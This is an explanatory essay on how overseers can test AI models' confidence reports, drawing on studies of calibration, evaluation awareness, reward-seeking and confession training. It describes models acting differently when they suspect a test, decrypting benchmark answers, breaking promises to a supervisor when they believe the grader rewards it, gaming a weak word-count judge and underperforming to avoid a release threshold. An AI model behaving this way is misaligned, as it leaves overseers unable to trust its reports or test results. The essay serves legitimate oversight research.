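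When a new kind of question arrives, an overseer could fit a new predictor, but this normally requires graded answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, get around this by using agreement between a model's answers:

1. Ask the model each of 400 ungraded questions twice, and record whether the two answers agree.
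2. On half of the questions, fit a predictor that estimates the chance of agreement from the model's activations at the end of its first answer.
3. Use the other half to correct the predictor's scores, so that about 80% of answers with a score of 80% agree with a second attempt.
4. In use, generate a single answer and take the corrected score as its confidence.

The score estimates agreement, and the overseer wants to know about accuracy. Let C be the score, S the chance that a second answer would agree with the first, and Z a number that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

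$$|E[Z \mid C] - C| \;\le\; |E[S \mid C] - C| + |E[Z - S \mid C]|$$

The left side is the calibration error at that score. The first term on the right is the error in predicting agreement. On average, it shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows, if later questions come from the same distribution. The second term is the gap between agreement and accuracy, which adding ungraded questions cannot reduce.

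Zollo and colleagues also tested their method on questions that differed from those used to fit it, where the guarantee about agreement no longer applies. They fitted it on mathematics problems in one group of languages and tested it on another, such as Romance and non-Romance languages, using eight languages in all. They did the same across two sets of mathematics problems, and across three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. The table gives average calibration errors.

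| Change | Token probability | Stated confidence | Agreement-based method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between groups of languages | 0.135 | 0.175 | 0.076 |
| Between sets of mathematics problems | 0.101 | 0.135 | 0.095 |
| Between sets of other questions | 0.290 | 0.398 | 0.157 |

The agreement-based method had the lowest error each time, but the changes still increased its error. When the questions matched those used for fitting, its error was 0.046 on mathematics and 0.119 on the other questions. Moving between sets of mathematics problems doubled the error and removed most of the method's advantage over token probability.

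A simpler version, which only corrected the token probabilities, degraded more. Its error on mathematics rose from 0.045 to 0.140 when the problem set changed, which is worse than making no correction. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in the common correction that divides a model's token scores by a single number. The number that works for one set of questions often fails in another domain.

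An overseer can refit an agreement-based predictor on new questions instead of reusing the old one, because refitting requires no grading. In the shop, someone could collect a few hundred of the overseas customers' questions and have the model answer each one twice. The overseer wouldn't need access to the model's internals either. In tests without a change of conditions, a version that used another model's representation of the question and answer had an AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.708 for the version that used the model's own activations.

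But refitting wouldn't reveal the change in the refund rules, because the model would give the same outdated answer both times. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits such consistent mistakes.

The experiments on trained confidence changed the subject or format of the questions, and those on agreement also changed the language. A model can detect such changes from the question. None of the experiments changed the right answers to familiar-looking questions, so they provide no evidence that a model's confidence would fall in that case.

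### Tests that a model recognises

Moving from a test to ordinary use is also a change in conditions, and a model may notice it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that in 96% of runs in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation.

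Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and a model might do so just as often in ordinary use. The problem arises if a model suspects a test more often when there is one and also behaves differently when it suspects one. Suppose a model admits its failures 98% of the time when it suspects a test and 80% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the overseer will measure

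$$0.96 \times 98\% + 0.04 \times 80\% \approx 97.3\%$$

If it suspects a test in only 10% of ordinary cases, the rate in use will be

$$0.10 \times 98\% + 0.90 \times 80\% = 81.8\%$$

Grading more test runs would make the estimate of 97.3% more precise without bringing it closer to 81.8%. The overseer could look only at runs in which the model suspected nothing, but there would be only about 40 of these in 1,000 test runs, giving a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Those runs might also be unusual in other ways.

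Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same statement made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

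*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), another LessWrong post, discusses an audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's tools found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and linked this to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether the audit's other results are too favourable or by how much.

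Recognising a test can also distort measured accuracy. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. An answer obtained that way may be correct, but it doesn't show that the model could find similar information for a user.

Accuracy on factual questions probably differs less between tests and ordinary use than effort, shortcuts and admissions of failure do, because a model that lacks a fact can't supply it in either setting. Stated confidence could also differ, since researchers measure its calibration in tests, where a model might state its doubts more carefully if it expects someone to grade them. An overseer can reduce this problem by grading a random sample of reports from ordinary use, as long as the model can't tell which ones will be graded.

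## Why a model's self-assessment needs an outside check

Grading reports takes time and expertise, so an overseer might ask the model to grade its own. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions, then judges whether each answer is right. If it still believes all its answers, it will mark all 1,000 right and report an accuracy of 100%. It would report the same figure whether 900 of the answers were right or only 500.

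### The driver and her fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who makes the same mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that her fuel gauge is reliable, but she believes whatever it shows without any evidence of this. When it reads "F", she believes that the tank is full and notes that the reading is correct. After many days of this, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never looked in the tank.

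Her eyesight, the gauge and her reasoning from many cases to a general rule are all reliable. If reliable processes are enough to justify beliefs, as reliabilists hold, her conclusion is justified. Vogel thinks it plainly isn't, and he counts this against reliabilism.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that this "problem of easy knowledge" affects any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know that it is reliable. The obvious remedy is to require them to know this first, but that brings back the kind of regress that Sellars faced, because the evidence that a source is reliable must also come from a source. James Van Cleve therefore argues that theories that rule out bootstrapping like Roxanne's lead to scepticism.

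William Alston accepts that bootstrapping can justify a belief. If eyesight is reliable, people can use it to compile a track record for eyesight and be justified in trusting the result. But he admits that if crystal-gazing is reliable, crystal-gazers can likewise show this from their own record. Such a record therefore doesn't help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, argues that an investigation that can't count against a conclusion can't support it either. He calls an investigation of a claim "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

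- The investigator isn't yet justified in believing the claim.
- She knows that the investigation won't justify her in believing that the claim is false.
- She knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify her in believing it.

Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has any and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. The jester has some, so his stories are all true, but the king learns nothing from them about whether the jester is a ladies' man. Titelbaum concludes that, apart from a few special cases such as memory loss, a correct theory of justification can't allow no-lose investigations. Roxanne's investigation is no-lose, and so is a model's check of its own answers if it approves every one.

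Jonathan Weisberg's diagnosis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Roxanne's conclusion is more probable given her beliefs about the tank than given the gauge readings she inferred them from. Likewise, a model's list of 1,000 answers doesn't show how many are right, and the model gives itself a perfect score only by treating those answers as facts.

These two diagnoses may let philosophers reject Roxanne's reasoning without faulting everyone who trusts their eyes, but they don't justify letting a model certify its own reliability. Alston's reply justifies that only if the model is already reliable, which is what the overseer is trying to find out.

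Real models do mark some of their own answers wrong, so their self-assessment isn't a no-lose investigation. But an overseer still can't turn it into an accuracy figure without outside help. Let a be the model's true accuracy, t the share of its right answers that it approves, and f the share of its wrong answers that it approves. The share it approves overall is

$$s = t\,a + f\,(1-a), \quad\text{so}\quad a = \frac{s-f}{t-f}$$

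Suppose the model approves 925 of its 1,000 answers. If it approves 95% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, its accuracy is 90%. If it approves the same share of right answers but 90% of wrong ones, its accuracy is 50%. The overseer needs to know both approval rates to tell these cases apart, and can find them only by grading some answers independently.

Roxanne could check her gas gauge with a dipstick. Titelbaum complains that philosophers say little about what makes such a check independent. An overseer's check should at least not share the model's errors. A second model trained on much the same text may share them. For example, three models agreed about whether they would solve most programming tasks and were nearly always wrong.

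### A record for the confidence figures

A model's statement that it is 90% sure is also a report, and an overseer needs a reason to believe it. This can seem to lead to a regress, in which the answer needs a confidence figure, that figure needs a second one for how far to trust it, and the second needs a third.

The regress stops once somebody grades a sample of the answers and checks how often those marked "90%" are right. This evidence comes from the outcomes, so the model doesn't have to estimate how sure it is of its own confidence.

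The overseer still has to trust the graders. A hospital might grade a model's diagnoses against laboratory results, and someone else may have tested the laboratory, but this chain of checks ends with methods that people trust without having proved them reliable. Human knowledge in general has this problem, and it doesn't justify letting the model certify itself, because the laboratory can still reveal errors that the model can't see.

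An overseer who relies on such a record also assumes that the model forms its confidence the same way when nobody is grading it. A fuel gauge is more likely than a model to work the same way whether or not anyone is checking it.

### Models that side with their grader

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. Asking a language model whether it is reliable raises a similar problem. A fuel gauge can be wrong, but it isn't rewarded for its readings. A language model is usually trained with reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores its outputs, so it may have learned to produce whatever the grader rewards, including when it assesses itself.

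*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this tendency. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model aiming to please the grader behaves identically to one aiming to do what the developers intend.

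The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in how often the two copies use a feature f:

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

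A positive difference means the model follows the grader's preference. The documents had to mention both parties because, in early trials, a model that learned one party's preference often attributed it to the others. Stating the preferences in the prompt wouldn't have worked well, since a model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested. To validate the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four tests.

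They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader. The versions differed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

In one experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it couldn't complete its task without breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this.

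| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completing tasks | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents. So the documents made a model that usually broke its promise keep it once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, rather than making an honest model dishonest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

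These versions aren't the o3 that OpenAI released, and o3 is now an old model. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and they can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one party. But a model trained elsewhere to cheat on coding tests gave a consistent result. On one coding feature, the average difference in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

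The study didn't test stated confidence. If confidence responds to beliefs about the grader the way promise-keeping did, a calibration record would hold only where the model has the same beliefs about what earns a reward. A reward-seeking model trained with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest reward for accurate confidence, would do best to report accurate figures when it thinks such a rule applies. In a conversation where it thinks confident answers earn more, the same model might write "95%" regardless of its actual estimate.

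### Not knowing and not telling

Suppose two models each give 200 answers a 95% chance of being right, and each model gets only 120 right. The first model has no information that these answers are doubtful, while the second has such information but still reports 95% because confident answers have scored well. Their track records are identical, so a reader can correct both by treating "95%" as 60%.

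The difference matters when conditions change. The first model's figures will go wrong when the questions become harder in a way it can't detect. The second model's figures can go wrong when its beliefs about the grader change, even if the questions stay the same. The remedies also differ, because the first model lacks information and the second lacks a reason to report it. Miao and Ungar found a case in between, where models' activations contained information about accuracy that their stated confidence didn't reflect. This could happen without any motive to mislead.

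Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to look for the second problem. They could teach one copy of a model that the grader prefers high confidence and users prefer caution, and teach another copy the reverse. If the two copies' answers were equally accurate but the first copy reported higher confidence, their reported confidence would depend on more than the information they had about their answers.

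### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove the motive for misreporting. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, it is prompted to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, states whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate judge scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats can earn a reward for admitting it without losing the reward for cheating.

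OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to make it cheat, break instructions or fail in other ways. On average, the probability that the model failed to comply and then didn't confess was 4.4%. This appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of failures left unconfessed depends on how often the model failed. It would be about 9% if the model failed in half of its responses, and 22% if it failed in a fifth of them.

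In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The tasks required sentences of particular lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge increasingly accepted such answers. The model could have tried to fool the same judge in its confessions, but they became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

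In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this by comparing how hard it is to solve a problem with how hard it is to confess honestly. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a fake solution, cheating earns more reward on average. If a dishonest confession would also trick the judge 50% of the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. This is likely, because the model can point to exactly what it did.

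Rewarding a model for admitting its failings works best when a judge can easily verify an admission and is likely to catch a false denial. But a confession that reports no failings is as hard to check as the answer itself. If the judge would find a subtle flaw only 1% of the time, but would misunderstand and reject 5% of honest admissions of it, the model would get more reward by not reporting the flaw. Giving the judge more computing power, or training the model on cases with flaws that the developers planted, could improve these odds, but only for flaws similar to those the judge can find or the developers thought of.

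Barak and colleagues report other limits. In a follow-up, training made models much more likely to admit bad behaviour on most tests, but results seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. Often on that test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below a score that would have stopped its release. The fixed format can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

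Most of the missed failures in OpenAI's experiments came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore addresses misreporting more than ignorance. It might have led Fable 5 to mention the repeated training runs it played down in its write-up for Epoch. It probably wouldn't have helped with the pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty setting for a discovery, because Astra didn't know it had made a mistake.

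When a model confesses, it can draw on its activations from when it wrote the answer. Barak and colleagues wonder whether this makes it better at confessing its own failings than at finding those in another model's work, but they hadn't tested this. If it is equally good at both, a separate reviewer could do the same job.

### Questions that nobody can grade

All of these checks are easier when somebody can eventually find out whether the model's answer was right. Suppose a government asks a model whether a pension reform will increase poverty among old people in 2060. Nobody can grade the answer in time for the grade to be useful. The overseer has three partial substitutes, and each depends on an assumption.

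One way to check a model is to look for inconsistency. An overseer can ask whether poverty will rise and, in a separate conversation, whether it will fall or stay the same. If the model says yes to both, at least one answer is wrong. Goldman similarly argues that if people's eyesight failed at random, they would notice because they would end up with many conflicting beliefs. But if it failed systematically, they would go on trusting it, according to an Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

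The same distinction determines what an overseer can learn from a model's consistency. Suppose a model answers each yes-or-no question twice and is right with probability a each time. If its errors are independent, the two answers agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

If its errors are independent, a model that is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree with itself on 82% of them when asked each one twice. An overseer who saw 82% agreement could infer 90% accuracy only by assuming that the errors are independent and that the model does better than chance, since a model that is right 10% of the time would also agree with itself on 82%. Disagreement on 18% of questions does prove that at least 9% of the answers are wrong, because each conflicting pair contains at least one wrong answer. Agreement doesn't prove that any of the answers are right, since beliefs can support one another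 and all be false.

The overseer can also extrapolate from questions that people can grade. If one-year forecasts marked "80%" have come true 80% of the time, thirty-year forecasts marked "80%" may do the same. This assumes that confidence and accuracy are related in the same way for both kinds of question. An overseer can test part of the assumption by fitting a correction to one-month forecasts and checking whether it works for one-year and then five-year forecasts, but the step from five years to thirty remains untested. The assumption is also doubtful for a reward-seeking model that can tell which questions nobody will grade. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model has no grader's approval to seek on those questions, so its good behaviour on graded questions may not carry over.

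The remaining option is to read the model's internal activity, which can reveal things the model doesn't write down. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. If a model's activations contained signs of doubt about the pension forecast while its answer was "95%", the overseer would have good reason not to rely on that figure.

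Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work internally. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that read their internal activity, but Lindsey doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

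Researchers who read a model's internal activity assume that they have interpreted the signals correctly and that the signals mean the same thing on new questions. They usually establish what a signal means from cases where they already know the truth, such as answers they have graded or lies they told the model to tell, so this method also involves extrapolation. Finding a warning sign is more informative than finding none. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little." Failure to find hidden doubt is similarly uninformative, because the model may have represented it in a form that nobody has learned to read.

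Even a perfect reading of a model would reveal only what the model represents. If the model had absorbed a mistaken assumption about birth rates from its training text, the reading would not show that the assumption was wrong. An economist with separate evidence about birth rates might still find the mistake.
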